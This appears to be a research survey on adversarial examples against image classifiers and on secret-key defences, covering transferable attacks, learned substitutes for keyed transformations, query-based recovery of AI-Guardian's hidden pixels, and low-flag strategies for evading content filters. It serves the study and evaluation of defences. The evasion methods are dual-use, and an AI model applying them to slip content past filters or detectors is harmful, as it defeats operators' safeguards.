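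The 2024 paper proved a similar result but allowed a third possibility, a watermark, which is a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner prove ownership. The newer proof removes the watermark and gives better guarantees. With ε = 0.01, the attack would cause errors at least 10% of the time while changing the flag rate by less than one percentage point. When Gluch and colleagues adapted the older argument to produce an attack with the same error rate, the flag rate could change by 80 points, too much for the attack to count as undetected.

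The guarantee for the defender is weaker. At the same setting, either f mislabels fewer than 25% of the attack inputs, or the flag rates differ by at least 0.00005. If the rule flags about half of all natural inputs, detecting a difference that small would take on the order of a hundred million inputs.

The theorem also does not determine which alternative holds for a given task. Its proof refers to a table of every possible circuit up to a certain size, which nobody could write down, so it gives no practical way to find the attack or the defence. Głuch and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a defender facing an attacker with budget T should use a budget of about T². That is enough for a defence to exist if the task allows one, but the defender would still have to find it.

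### From transferable attacks back to cryptography

The circle and public-key tasks both use encryption, and Głuch and colleagues prove that every task with a transferable attack must involve something similar. Any such task yields two distributions that are easy to sample from and statistically very different, but that no circuit up to a certain size can tell apart. Cryptographers call these an EFID pair, for "efficiently samplable, statistically far and computationally indistinguishable". The theorem applies only if the attack works against defenders at least as large as the attacker.

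One distribution consists of batches of natural inputs and the other of batches from the attacker. Both are easy to sample, and small circuits cannot tell them apart because the attack goes undetected. They are still statistically far apart, since comparing a trained, accurate classifier's answers with the true labels would show few mistakes on natural batches and many on the attacker's. This comparison may be too hard for any efficient party, but statistical distance does not depend on how much computing time it takes to tell the distributions apart.

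In the public-key task, for instance, someone with unlimited time could decrypt each input and compare the two bits, which always match in natural inputs but differ in half of the attack inputs.

Oded Goldreich proved in 1990 that EFID pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. These generators stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random, and they are enough to build symmetric encryption. Głuch and colleagues caution that their own pairs may not yield encryption, because sampling from them requires access to examples from the task, so Goldreich's construction does not automatically apply. Even so, a task with a transferable attack must contain a problem that is hard for circuits of the defenders' size. The converse by Garg and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion from the defender's side.

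### Secret keys and photographs

A transferable attack must beat every defender up to a given size, including one who scrambles inputs with a secret key, because the definition allows defenders to use private randomness. If a task has such an attack, a key does not help. But a task with no adversarial defence, as Gluch and colleagues define it, might still have a good key-based one, because their defender must publish a working model, whereas Taran and colleagues keep part of the classifier secret.

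Nobody has shown that a transferable attack exists for labelling photographs. In the public-key task, the correct answer depends on a ciphertext that the defender cannot read, but anyone can see what a photograph shows. Garg and colleagues treat human judgement as the robust standard for images. If some circuit within the size limit could label every natural-looking photograph as reliably as people do, no transferable attack could exist, because it would have to fool that circuit too. Today's classifiers are less reliable than people under attack, but this does not show that every possible classifier of their size would fail.

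## Whether an attacker can imitate the secret transformation

Theory does not settle whether a secret key can protect a classifier of photographs, so the dispute depends on experiments. Supporters of image scrambling argue that an attacker without the key cannot work out how the system responds to a changed pixel. Critics reply that the attacker does not need the key for this. The attacker may be able to train a substitute that responds to changes in roughly the same way as the secret transformation, which would give a usable gradient.

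### Four ways around the key

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, sort attacks by the access they require. The table applies this approach to key-based defences.

| Route | Classifier's weights | Labelled images | Answers computed with the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess keys and test each guess | Needed to score the guesses | A small batch | Not needed |
| Learn a substitute for the keyed step | Needed | A training set | Not needed |
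| Attack a surrogate model and submit the result | Not needed | A training set | Not needed, but useful |
| Search for an adversarial example by queries | Not needed | Only the image to alter | Needed, usually many |

A larger number of possible keys makes guessing the key harder but doesn't hinder the other attacks, which don't involve finding it. An attacker with query access can also combine attacks by labelling the training images with the defended classifier and training the surrogate on those labels, which makes the surrogate a closer copy of the classifier.

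An attacker can sometimes learn the secret itself by querying the model. AI-Guardian, a related defence, overwrites certain pixels of every input with a secret pattern. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes how an attacker can find those pixels. The attacker submits a blank image, then images that each change one pixel of it, and notes which pixels have no effect on the scores. This takes 1,025 queries for a 32 × 32 image. The method identified the overwritten pixels without error in all 100 models tested.

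### LINAC, a transformation that is harder to copy

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) proposes a key-based defence called Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC) and shows how to break an older key-based defence.

A computer normally stores an image as a grid of colours. An implicit neural representation instead stores it in the weights of a small neural network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. LINAC trains such a network for every image it receives. For a CIFAR-10 image the steps are:

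1. Set up a small network with five hidden layers of 256 units. The key, a secret 64-bit number, determines its random starting weights.
2. Train the network to reproduce this one image, using 32 pixels at a time in an order that the key also determines. Stop after ten passes through the image, or 320 training steps.
3. For each pixel, ignore the colour that the network returns and record the 256 numbers in its middle layer.
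4. Give the resulting 32 × 32 × 256 array to an ordinary classifier trained on arrays made with the same key.

The small network starts from the same weights for every image, so similar images produce similar arrays and the classifier can learn from them. The classifier labels 93.08% of clean images correctly. Because training stops early, the small network reproduces the image only roughly, and the defence depends on this loss of detail. When Rusu and colleagues trained for 100 passes and used the final colours instead of the middle layer, the protection disappeared.

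Their attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the classifier's weights, but has neither the key nor any answers computed with it. To test whether an attacker could guess the key, they tried 100,000 random keys on batches of 100 images. The classifier's accuracy averaged about 30% with a wrong key, and the best wrong key gave 57%.

Guessing the key is more likely to work against a defence with fewer keys. Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, scramble an image, pass it through a network that removes adversarial noise, and unscramble it before classification. They point out that if several keys have the same effect, an attacker needs to guess only one of them. They count 47 million keys for a 32 × 32 image and consider it very unlikely that attacker and defender would pick the same one by chance. But an attacker who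 has the denoiser's weights could try every key on one image, which would mean processing about as many images as Rusu and colleagues' classifier did during training. Hu and colleagues tested gradient attacks that used the wrong keys, which does not address an exhaustive search.

### Learning a substitute for the secret step

Rusu and colleagues designed an attack for cases where the attacker has the classifier's weights but cannot run the secret transformation. They called it Parametric Bypass Approximation, or PBA. Let t be the secret transformation and f the classifier behind it, so that the full system computes f(t(x)). The attacker puts a trainable function h in front of f and chooses its parameters ψ to minimise the average of

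J(f(h(x; ψ)), y)

over labelled training images, where J is the usual classification loss. The weights of f stay fixed. Once f(h(x)) labels images well, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on it and submits the results to the real system.

A block of two pixels shows why this can work without finding the key. Suppose the key swaps the pixels x₁ and x₂, and the classifier computes 5z₁ − 5z₂ from the scrambled values z₁ and z₂. The whole system therefore computes 5x₂ − 5x₁. The attacker knows the weights 5 and −5 and looks for a substitute of the form

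z₁ = ax₁ + bx₂

z₂ = cx₁ + dx₂.

The true swap has a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0. But a = −1, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0 gives the same score for every image, although it is not a shuffle. From either one, the attacker learns that lowering x₁ and raising x₂ will increase the score.

Rusu and colleagues attacked AprilPyone and Kiya's 4 × 4 pixel shuffling using a single linear layer as the substitute. Each block has 48 values, so the layer has 48 × 48 = 2,304 adjustable numbers. One setting of these numbers reproduces the secret shuffle exactly, so the attacker knows that a perfect substitute exists. Training the layer is also much easier than searching through shuffles. AprilPyone and Kiya's own key search swapped two positions at a time and could get stuck, whereas gradient descent adjusts all 2,304 numbers slightly at each step.

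AprilPyone and Kiya had written that the key "cannot be extracted from the training data nor the model". The attack does not literally contradict this, because it does not need to recover the key. But the weights of a network trained on a particular scrambling are suited to it, and they contain enough information for an attacker to build a working substitute.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if all four attack methods in that row fail on it. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

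| Where the attacker computes the adversarial examples | Pixel shuffling, ℓ∞ | Pixel shuffling, ℓ2 | LINAC, ℓ∞ | LINAC, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 60.65% | 90.41% | 81.91% | 86.06% |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 30.61% | 85.29% | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 21.17% | 69.00% | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| Ten surrogates with guessed keys | – | – | 75.64% | 83.48% |
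| Ten surrogates that roughly reconstruct the image | – | – | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| The real classifier behind a learned substitute | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.32% | 61.23% |

The learned substitute reduced the pixel-shuffling classifier's robust accuracy to zero, even though the classifier labelled about 97% of clean images correctly. In AprilPyone and Kiya's earlier tests of pixel shuffling, PGD with the attacker's own key had succeeded only 3.30% of the time.

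LINAC did better. The substitute for LINAC was a single convolutional layer, a set of small filters with about 7,200 adjustable numbers. The classifier labelled 95.35% of clean images correctly with this layer, more than with LINAC itself. PGD reduced that accuracy to 0%, yet many of its adversarial examples failed against the real system. So the classifier's weights are not robust, and LINAC's protection comes from the mismatch between the real transformation and the substitute. Rusu and colleagues plotted the boundaries between classes and found them much smoother with the substitute than with LINAC.

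A better substitute might narrow that mismatch, because one convolutional layer cannot do everything that a freshly trained network does to each image. Rusu and colleagues did not report trying a larger substitute. A stronger attack could only lower the 35.32%, so that figure is an upper bound on LINAC's accuracy under attack at this budget. Rusu and colleagues present LINAC as a way to hinder attacks, "without making any claims of robustness". LINAC also compares poorly with the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark, which has slightly higher clean accuracy and reaches 75.28% against an attacker who knows everything.

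LINAC's higher figures for ℓ2 attacks may partly reflect the smaller change allowed. An 8/255 change to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget in these tests.

### Replying with several keys

MaungMaung and colleagues accepted that adaptive attacks could bypass block-wise scrambling and responded with the ConvMixer that picks one of five secret pairs of end layers at random for each image. AprilPyone and Kiya had assumed the attacker could steal the trained weights, but MaungMaung and colleagues keep the new end layers secret along with the keys. This rules out PBA, which needs those weights.

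More keys did not help against attacks computed on the public model. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was 64.74% with one key, 64.75% with three and 64.74% with five. Random selection could still help against an attacker who adapts to one fixed set of end layers.

In an adaptive test by MaungMaung and colleagues, the attacker trained end layers under guessed keys and attacked this imitation. The attack averaged the gradient over the imitation's random choices, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The researchers then submitted the results to the real five-key system, using 1,000 images that the system had labelled correctly.

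| Guessed keys in the attacker's imitation | Attacks that succeeded, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Attacks that succeeded, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.46% | 7.13% |
| 3 | 10.93% | 7.62% |
| 5 | 14.77% | 8.41% |

These rates are low, but they rise each time the attacker guesses more keys. An attacker can keep adding keys, since each takes only one pass through the ImageNet training data. MaungMaung and colleagues tested at most five and wrote that their defence needs further testing against adaptive attacks.

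This design depends heavily on keeping the end layers secret. If the key shuffles each patch b with the permutation matrix Π, the patch embedding W turns it into WΠb. A single matrix V = WΠ produces the same output from the unshuffled patch. An attacker with the other weights could therefore train V directly, and a perfect substitute would exist, as it did for AprilPyone and Kiya's original scheme. None of the Tokyo group's published tests of these patch-based models includes this attack.

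### Choosing among models at random

The group also concedes, in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024), that keyed models remain vulnerable to black-box attacks, which do not require the key. Their defence combines four vision transformers, each retrained on images shuffled under its own key. The system runs all four on every image, picks three or four of the outputs at random and averages them. An attacker who submits the same image twice may get different scores, which makes it harder to tell whether a small change has helped.

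They tested the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients. The fourth, Square, tries random changes and keeps those that improve its score. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, the fuller account by the same group, adds results for a single keyed model and for five models.

| Classifier | Clean images | Strongest gradient attack | Square | All of AutoAttack |
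|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Four keyed transformers, all averaged | 98.27% | 98.18% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| Four keyed transformers, random selection | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |
| Five keyed transformers, random selection | 98.23% | 98.18% | 80.08% | 79.85% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, random selection among four models raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.37% to 66.33%. The large improvement against Square on both datasets comes from the random selection, since four keyed models without it did almost as badly as one.

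But an attacker can remove this randomness by averaging, as with the noise that RobPI adds to encrypted scores. If each model is equally likely to be left out, the average over many answers is the average of all four models, which is the same as the ensemble without random selection that Square reduced to 1.54%. With four models, there are five possible selections, because the system uses either all four or any three. If the selections are equally likely, an attacker who repeats a query will see all five after about 11 attempts on average, and can then calculate the exact average of the four models. The attack would take roughly 11 times as many queries, assuming the system returns scores. AutoAttack has a version that averages over randomness, which MaungMaung and colleagues used, but Iijima and colleagues report only the standard version.

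### Whether attacks transfer between keys

A random ensemble also needs its models to have different weaknesses, so that an image that fools one does not fool the rest. Iijima and colleagues cite Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, as evidence. That study included vision transformers only in unencrypted form. Its encrypted models were all ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks.

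Tanaka and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a ResNet-18 trained with 4 × 4 pixel shuffling and tested them on other models. With their strongest attack, 100% succeeded against a model with the same key and 25.84% against one with a different key, which supports the idea that different keys reduce transfer. But an attacker who ignored the key and computed adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-18 succeeded 99.29% of the time against the shuffled model.

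The size of the images may explain that result. Tanaka and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels before scrambling them, so each original pixel covers about 7 × 7 pixels in the enlarged image. A 4 × 4 block is smaller than that, so shuffling it mixes up the colours but barely disturbs any shapes. The same attack succeeded 56.04% of the time with 16 × 16 blocks, and 24.37% of the time with 16 × 16 blocks and FFX encryption.

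Iijima and colleagues provide better evidence about transformers because they tested the ensemble itself. They gave the attacker some of the four keys and ran a gradient attack.

| Keys the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.22% |
| 1 | 95.65% |
| 2 | 27.86% |
| 4 | 0.26% |

An attacker with one key can compute accurate gradients for one model, yet the ensemble still labels nearly every image correctly, so the adversarial examples must rarely fool the other three. But giving each model its own key does not ensure that the models make different mistakes, which may also depend on how the operator trains them. MaungMaung and colleagues found that fully retrained transformers withstood attacks computed with a guessed key, while versions trained with LoRA, which takes less compute, failed almost completely when the blocks were large.

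### Why weak defences can look strong

If a defence makes the attacker's gradient wrong or impossible to compute, a gradient-based attack misses adversarial examples even when they are close to the original input, so the measured robust accuracy stays high. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Gradient attacks without the keys left the accuracy of four averaged transformers at 98.18%, almost the same as on clean images. Square, which uses neither gradients nor keys, found adversarial examples for nearly every image within the same budget. Mahmood and colleagues warn that this reverses a familiar rule of cryptography, that a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. They tested nine recent defences of various kinds against black-box attacks, and seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

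Randomness can mislead an evaluation in a similar way. The system behaves slightly differently at each step of the attack, so the attacker can mistake chance variation for the effect of a change. Averaging over many runs makes the real effect measurable again. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence of its own, reports that the robust accuracy of JPEG compression and of a method that applies many random transformations fell to nearly zero under adaptive attacks.

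A fixed secret key needs different treatment because it stays the same across queries. AprilPyone and Kiya averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys to find changes that would fool a typical keyed model. This works only if the real model has the same weaknesses as the typical one. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that relies on a secret string of bits. It uses a more careful version of this attacker, who averages over several guesses about how the defender generated the bits. PBA has an advantage over both attacks because it learns from the actual trained weights, which depend on the real key.

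An adaptive evaluation is one that designs its attacks around the defence. For a key-based defence, the experiments above suggest several requirements:

- **Use everything the attacker has.** An attacker with the trained weights should learn a substitute as well as guess keys. An attacker with query access should see answers computed with the right key.
- **Attack from many surrogates.** LINAC's ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 81.91% against examples from one undefended network, but 37.04% against those from 23 different models combined.
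- **Include attacks that do not use gradients,** and average over any randomness in the defence.
- **Count the worst result for each image.** A defence fails on an image if any of the attacks succeeds.
- **Try the evaluation on weaker defences.** Rusu and colleagues applied theirs to four defences based on compression or simplified images, and none kept more than 2.26% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

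Rusu and colleagues tested pixel shuffling, which another group had proposed, and broke it completely. No comparable outside test seems to exist for LINAC or the encrypted ensembles from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for both still comes from their developers. The lack of a PBA test matters especially for the proposal to give each phone or car its own keyed model, because someone who takes the device apart may be able to copy the weights even if a secure chip protects the key.

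## Whether an attacker can check that an adversarial input succeeds

Some of the candidate inputs an attacker produces with a surrogate model will fail against the real classifier. The verification problem is finding out which ones work. Suppose each candidate independently has a one-in-five chance of working. An attacker who can safely test 20 candidates has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, but an attacker who has to use a single untested candidate has an 80% chance of failing.

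### Reading the answer and judging it

To check whether an adversarial input succeeds, an attacker needs to know the defended classifier's answer and the correct answer. When the input is a slightly altered version of a familiar photograph, the attacker already knows the correct answer. If the original shows a cat, a person would still see a cat in the altered version, so any other label is a success. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer only has to check for that answer. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a visitor who wants a face-recognition system to accept them as an administrator will know immediately whether it has.

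Checking success takes more work with malware, because an attacker who alters a malicious PDF to get it past a detector must also check that the file is still harmful. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) counts queries to the detector separately from queries to a "tester", which checks the altered file's behaviour. Against a detector called Hidost, the paper's search method needed as few as 427 detector queries but up to 2,073 tester queries.

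Success can be even harder to check when outputs are open-ended. When a system replies with a paragraph or a computer program, many different replies are acceptable, and only an expert may be able to recognise a bad one. An attacker could therefore read every reply and still not know which attempts had worked.

### What each arrangement lets the attacker see

The table compares the main arrangements for an attacker who already knows the right answer.

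| Arrangement and attacker | Can the attacker choose the input? | Can the attacker read the answer? | How the attacker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-based defence that returns labels to anyone | Yes | Yes | Submit the candidate |
| Key-based defence in which users supply the key | Yes, but only under a wrong key | Yes, but it says little about the right key | Get access to a user's key |
| Protected program, attacker at the host | No | Yes, for the sensor's own inputs | No direct way |
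| Protected program, attacker in front of the sensor | Yes, by changing the scene | Only through what the system does next | Stage the scene and watch |
| Homomorphic inference, attacker is the client | Yes | Yes, after decrypting it | Submit the candidate |
| Encrypted weights, attacker at the machine | Yes | No | Watch what the key holder does next |

Only the protected program stops the attacker at the host from choosing test inputs. In the design by Di Crescenzo and colleagues, the host lacks the key, so it cannot alter an image and run the program again. Homomorphic inference gives the attacker the most information because the client decrypts a score for every class. Xue and colleagues add noise to those scores, which makes each check less reliable but does not prevent it.

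An attacker who cannot read the classifier's answer may still be able to infer it from what happens next, such as a gate opening, a post appearing on a website or an insurer paying a claim. This feedback can take days, which particularly hampers query-based attacks because they use each answer to choose the next input. RayS, an efficient attack that uses only labels, typically takes 328 queries to find an adversarial change within 8/255 on ImageNet, which would take almost 11 months at one answer a day. An attacker who has already prepared 20 candidate inputs on a surrogate model can instead submit them all at once and learn the results the next day.

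### When a failed test has a price

Some classifiers exist to catch bad inputs, so a failed test can alert the operator. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider someone trying to get a forbidden image past a website's filter. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier gives it the bad label that the attacker wants to avoid. An unflagged query costs almost nothing, but a flagged one may cost the attacker an account. They measure an attack's cost as

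(all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag).

In ImageNet tests, at least half of the queries in every existing attack measured were flagged. For RayS, 244 of 328 queries were flagged. If each flag carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker using RayS would have about a 9% chance (0.99²⁴⁴) of finishing without being banned.

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flags by changing how an attack finds the boundary between two labels. If the boundary lies somewhere along 100 steps between a forbidden image and a harmless one, repeatedly halving the interval finds it in about seven queries, roughly half of them flagged. Starting from the harmless end and moving one step at a time may take 100 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise between these methods cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but used two to three times as many unflagged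 queries. The reduction in flags would raise the 9% to between 31% and 37%. The trade-off was much worse for attacks that limit the ℓ2 norm, where the stealthiest version cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and made at least 350 times more unflagged ones.

### A classifier with hidden coin tosses

Shi and colleagues designed a defence against an attacker who cannot test the final input. Their "security challenge", in which only the classifier's random bits are secret, has two rounds:

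1. The attacker submits a list of queries and receives a label for each. The attacker must write the whole list in advance, so no query can depend on an earlier answer.
2. The attacker returns one change ρ to a given image x, without testing it. The attack fails if the classifier abstains.

The defence is a random ensemble. For CIFAR-10, the operator splits the ten classes into two groups by tossing a coin for each class, then trains a network to tell the groups apart. The operator does this M times with new coin tosses, so each class has a codeword consisting of its M tosses. To classify an image, the system runs all M networks and finds the class whose codeword best matches their outputs. It abstains if the outputs differ from that codeword in at least a fraction r of the positions.

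Suppose M is 1,000 and r is 0.1. Cats and dogs fall into different groups in about 500 networks, and an attacker who wants a cat to pass for a dog has to flip most of those outputs. If a change flips each one with probability 70%, about 150 outputs will still disagree with the dog codeword. The limit is 100, so the system will usually abstain. Let δ be the probability that the change fails on one such network, here 0.3. The proof limits the chance that any particular wrong class wins to

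exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²) = exp(−5) ≈ 0.7%.

Adding this up over nine wrong classes gives at most about 6%. With 2,000 networks the total falls below 0.05%.

The bound requires r to be less than δ/2, but r must also be higher than a single network's ordinary error rate, or the system will abstain on too many clean images. Shi and colleagues note that this makes the ensemble a poor match for adversarial training, which tends to raise the ordinary error rate.

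Shi and colleagues prove by reduction that anyone who can beat the ensemble in this challenge can also find a change that fools a single randomly grouped network almost every time. The ensemble is therefore secure if no permitted change does that, which they assume but do not prove. They chose this assumption because it concerns one network that the attacker cannot query, which makes it easier to test than the security of the whole ensemble.

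The proof must also show that the labels from the first round reveal almost nothing about any single network. One network can change the ensemble's answer only if the other networks' outputs put the ensemble exactly at the threshold. Shi and colleagues calculate that this is extremely unlikely, but their calculation treats every pattern of outputs as equally likely. An attacker could train practice ensembles and blend two images until about 10% of the networks disagree with the cat codeword. With M at 1,000, the other outputs would then fall exactly at the threshold for about 4% of possible keys. One such label would still reveal very little, but this step of the proof fails for such queries, and the theorem requires it to hold for every query.

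To test their assumption, Shi and colleagues trained 40 random networks on CIFAR-10. They computed image changes within 8/255 on an ordinary network and measured how often each change flipped a random network's output. For most pairs of classes, the changes failed often enough to support the assumption. Frogs were the exception. Many images could be turned into "frogs" with high probability, perhaps because a network learns to detect frogs whatever other classes share their group. Because the assumption covers every permitted change, testing two attack methods could refute it but not confirm it.

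Shi and colleagues have only experimental evidence about queries that depend on earlier answers. They ran a standard benchmark in which a surrogate gets new labels from the ensemble over ten rounds, and the ensemble resisted the attack well when r was low. The test was mild because the surrogate was a simple two-layer network and the attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method.

They describe labels for chosen inputs as the main source of a black-box attacker's power. An attacker can use these labels to improve a surrogate model and to confirm that the final input works. Their challenge lets the attacker improve the surrogate to a limited extent but not confirm the final input. If a service answers anyone, the attacker can submit x + ρ, see that the system abstained, and try something else.

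### Checking answers that the defender cannot read

With homomorphic inference, the client can check an answer that the server cannot read. Gluch and colleagues call this imbalance "asymmetric verifiability" and build a theoretical task around it. The task is generative, meaning that a question can have many valid answers.

The task uses a long computation with no shortcuts, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A question gives the computation's state after ℓ steps and a short proof that it is correct. A valid answer gives the state at least √ℓ steps later, with its own proof. For a question at step 100, the state at step 110 or any later step is enough. Natural questions come from very early steps, half from step 1 and a quarter from step 2. Half of all natural questions are encrypted, and their answers must be encrypted too.

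The encryption is identity-based, so anyone can encrypt to a named identity but only the holder of that identity's key can decrypt. Each encrypted example includes the key for some other identity. The attacker collects these keys and attacks a published model as follows:

1. Encrypt an early question to an identity whose key the attacker has.
2. Run the published model on the ciphertext, decrypt the answer and check its proof.
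3. If the answer is valid, use it as the next question and return to step 1.
4. If it is invalid, try again with new encryptions of the same question. If they all fail, send the defender another new encryption of that question.

The attacker is almost certain to find a failure, because the model can return only states that its trainer had time to compute. If training reached step one million, the attacker needs at most about 2,000 valid answers to get there, because each one moves the attacker at least √ℓ steps forward. After that, the model has no valid answer to return.

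Step 4 involves repetition because a model may answer some encryptions of a question correctly and not others. If a model were right more than half the time, 20 failures in a row would happen less than once in a million attempts. After 20 failures, the attacker can therefore be confident that a new encryption will fail at least about half the time. The attacker does not reuse a ciphertext that has already failed, because a ciphertext chosen for its effect on the model might look unusual to the defender.

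A defender who could read the question would see a step number near one million and know the question was not natural, but the encryption hides the number. To match the natural mix, the attacker sends an ordinary readable question half the time, so the model's overall error rate is at least about 25%.

The defender can still answer correctly by doing some of the work after the question arrives. A question at step 999,900 already contains the state at that step, so the defender only needs to run the computation for about 1,000 more steps. Homomorphic encryption lets the defender do this without reading the question. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence. Apart from overheads, answering each question takes roughly the square root of the work that went into training. In a second version of the task, examples replace computing time as the resource, and the defender collects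 fresh ones after the question arrives.

Testing an adversarial input on a copy of a model is useful only if the copy behaves like the system that the attacker will face. Against an active defence, the attacker has correctly found a failure in the published model, but the deployed system is different.

Active defences do not have this advantage in classification, where a defender could include the extra computation in the rule that flags suspicious inputs. Any disagreement with the published model's label would then reveal an error, as in the proof for classification, so an ordinary defence can achieve the same result. The proof for the generative task also relies on several advanced cryptographic tools. In practice, defences that compute after the input arrives have performed poorly. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, who found that none of the ones they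 tested improved on static defences, although all required more computation.

### The odds of a blind attack

An attacker who cannot check anything can still try. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The defender catches each failed try with probability q and then shuts the attacker out. To succeed on the second try, the attacker must first fail without being caught, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding up all the tries gives the probability of a success before detection:

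p + (1 − p)(1 − q)p + … = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, this is 0.2/0.6, or one third. The table shows other combinations.

| Chance that a try succeeds | 1% of failures caught | 10% caught | 50% caught | All caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

Even if the defender detects every failed attempt, the attacker still gets one try. Detection therefore helps a great deal against an attack that often fails, but much less against one that usually succeeds the first time.

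A blind attacker also does not know when to stop. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, three tries give a 31% chance of success before detection, close to the maximum of 33%. But the chance of completing all three tries without being caught is 0.6³, or about 22%. An attacker who could see the first success would stop there and avoid the remaining risk.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, but often they are not. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100 adversarial examples from each of many source images and tested every example on 100 target networks. Examples from the same image tended to fool a similar share of the targets. On MNIST, the standard deviation of this share was 0.02 among examples from one image and 0.18 among all examples. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.19 and 0.45.

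Suppose that attacks succeed 80% of the time on one image in five and 5% of the time on the others, so the average is still 20%. If half of all failures are caught, an attacker who keeps trying the same image succeeds before detection about 25% of the time, compared with 33% if every image had the same 20% success rate. If one image in five always worked and the rest never did, retrying would not help and the figure would be 20%. An attacker who switches to a new image each time gets back to 33%, but someone who needs to disguise their own face cannot do that.

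Correlation also affects attacks on many devices. If 1,000 cars share one key, a change with a 20% chance of success might fool all of them or none. If each car has its own key and the results are independent, the same change will fool about 200. Separate keys do not lower the expected number of cars fooled, and they make it almost certain that some will be fooled. However, they help against an attacker who buys one car to test the change.

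### Estimating success from surrogates

An attacker who cannot query the real system can estimate the probability that an adversarial input will fool it by building several surrogate models and counting how many of them the input fools. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) formalises this idea by treating the unknown target as a probability distribution over possible models. Against a key-based defence, the attacker could train each surrogate under a different guessed key.

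Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker cannot use such estimates to determine whether a particular example will work. In their strictest test, the attacker knew the target's architecture, training method and training data, so the surrogate and the targets differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an example still fooled only 8% of the targets on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

Katzir and Elovici then made matching examples on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights. The two surrogates' examples had the same result against a target 80% of the time. Much of this agreement came from examples that never fooled any target. Without those, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% when the target had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. They conclude that transfer attacks pose little threat from attackers who must not fail. Their example is a person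 trying to get past face recognition at an airport, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the attack that Katzir and Elovici used produces examples just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to make them fail. An attacker who wanted examples to transfer would push them further past the boundary. The similarity among examples from one image also makes success easier to predict, because an attacker could train 100 practice networks and keep only the images whose examples fool most of them. On MNIST, a few images reached 80%. That rate could be enough for a spammer, though it would still leave the airport attacker uncertain.

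An attacker's estimates also depend on the practice models resembling the target. When Katzir and Elovici replaced the target networks with random forests, which combine many decision trees, the average success rate on MNIST rose from 8% to 74%. The correlation between an example's success against the networks and its success against the forests was only 0.24.

Choosing a good surrogate without feedback is difficult. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found that a surrogate's rank did not significantly predict how well its adversarial examples transferred. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends surrogates that are sensitive to a compact set of pixels, because the target may smooth away changes made elsewhere. *Towards Predicting the Success of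 Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) tried to predict success without knowing which attack would be used, and found only one earlier attempt to predict the success of black-box attacks.

Even a few queries help an attacker considerably. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, found that an attacker who picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who attacks the target directly with queries. Their method uses a few preliminary queries to find the best surrogate. An operator who allows only a handful of queries per user may therefore still help the attacker raise p.

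Published transfer rates may overstate the success of an attacker who knows little about the target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that many supposedly black-box attacks rely on the target's training data or its number of classes, which inflates their measured success. Most tests of key-based defences also give the attacker the training data. However, *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) reports reasonable transfer to ordinary networks from surrogates trained on as few as 20 images from two classes, without any queries.

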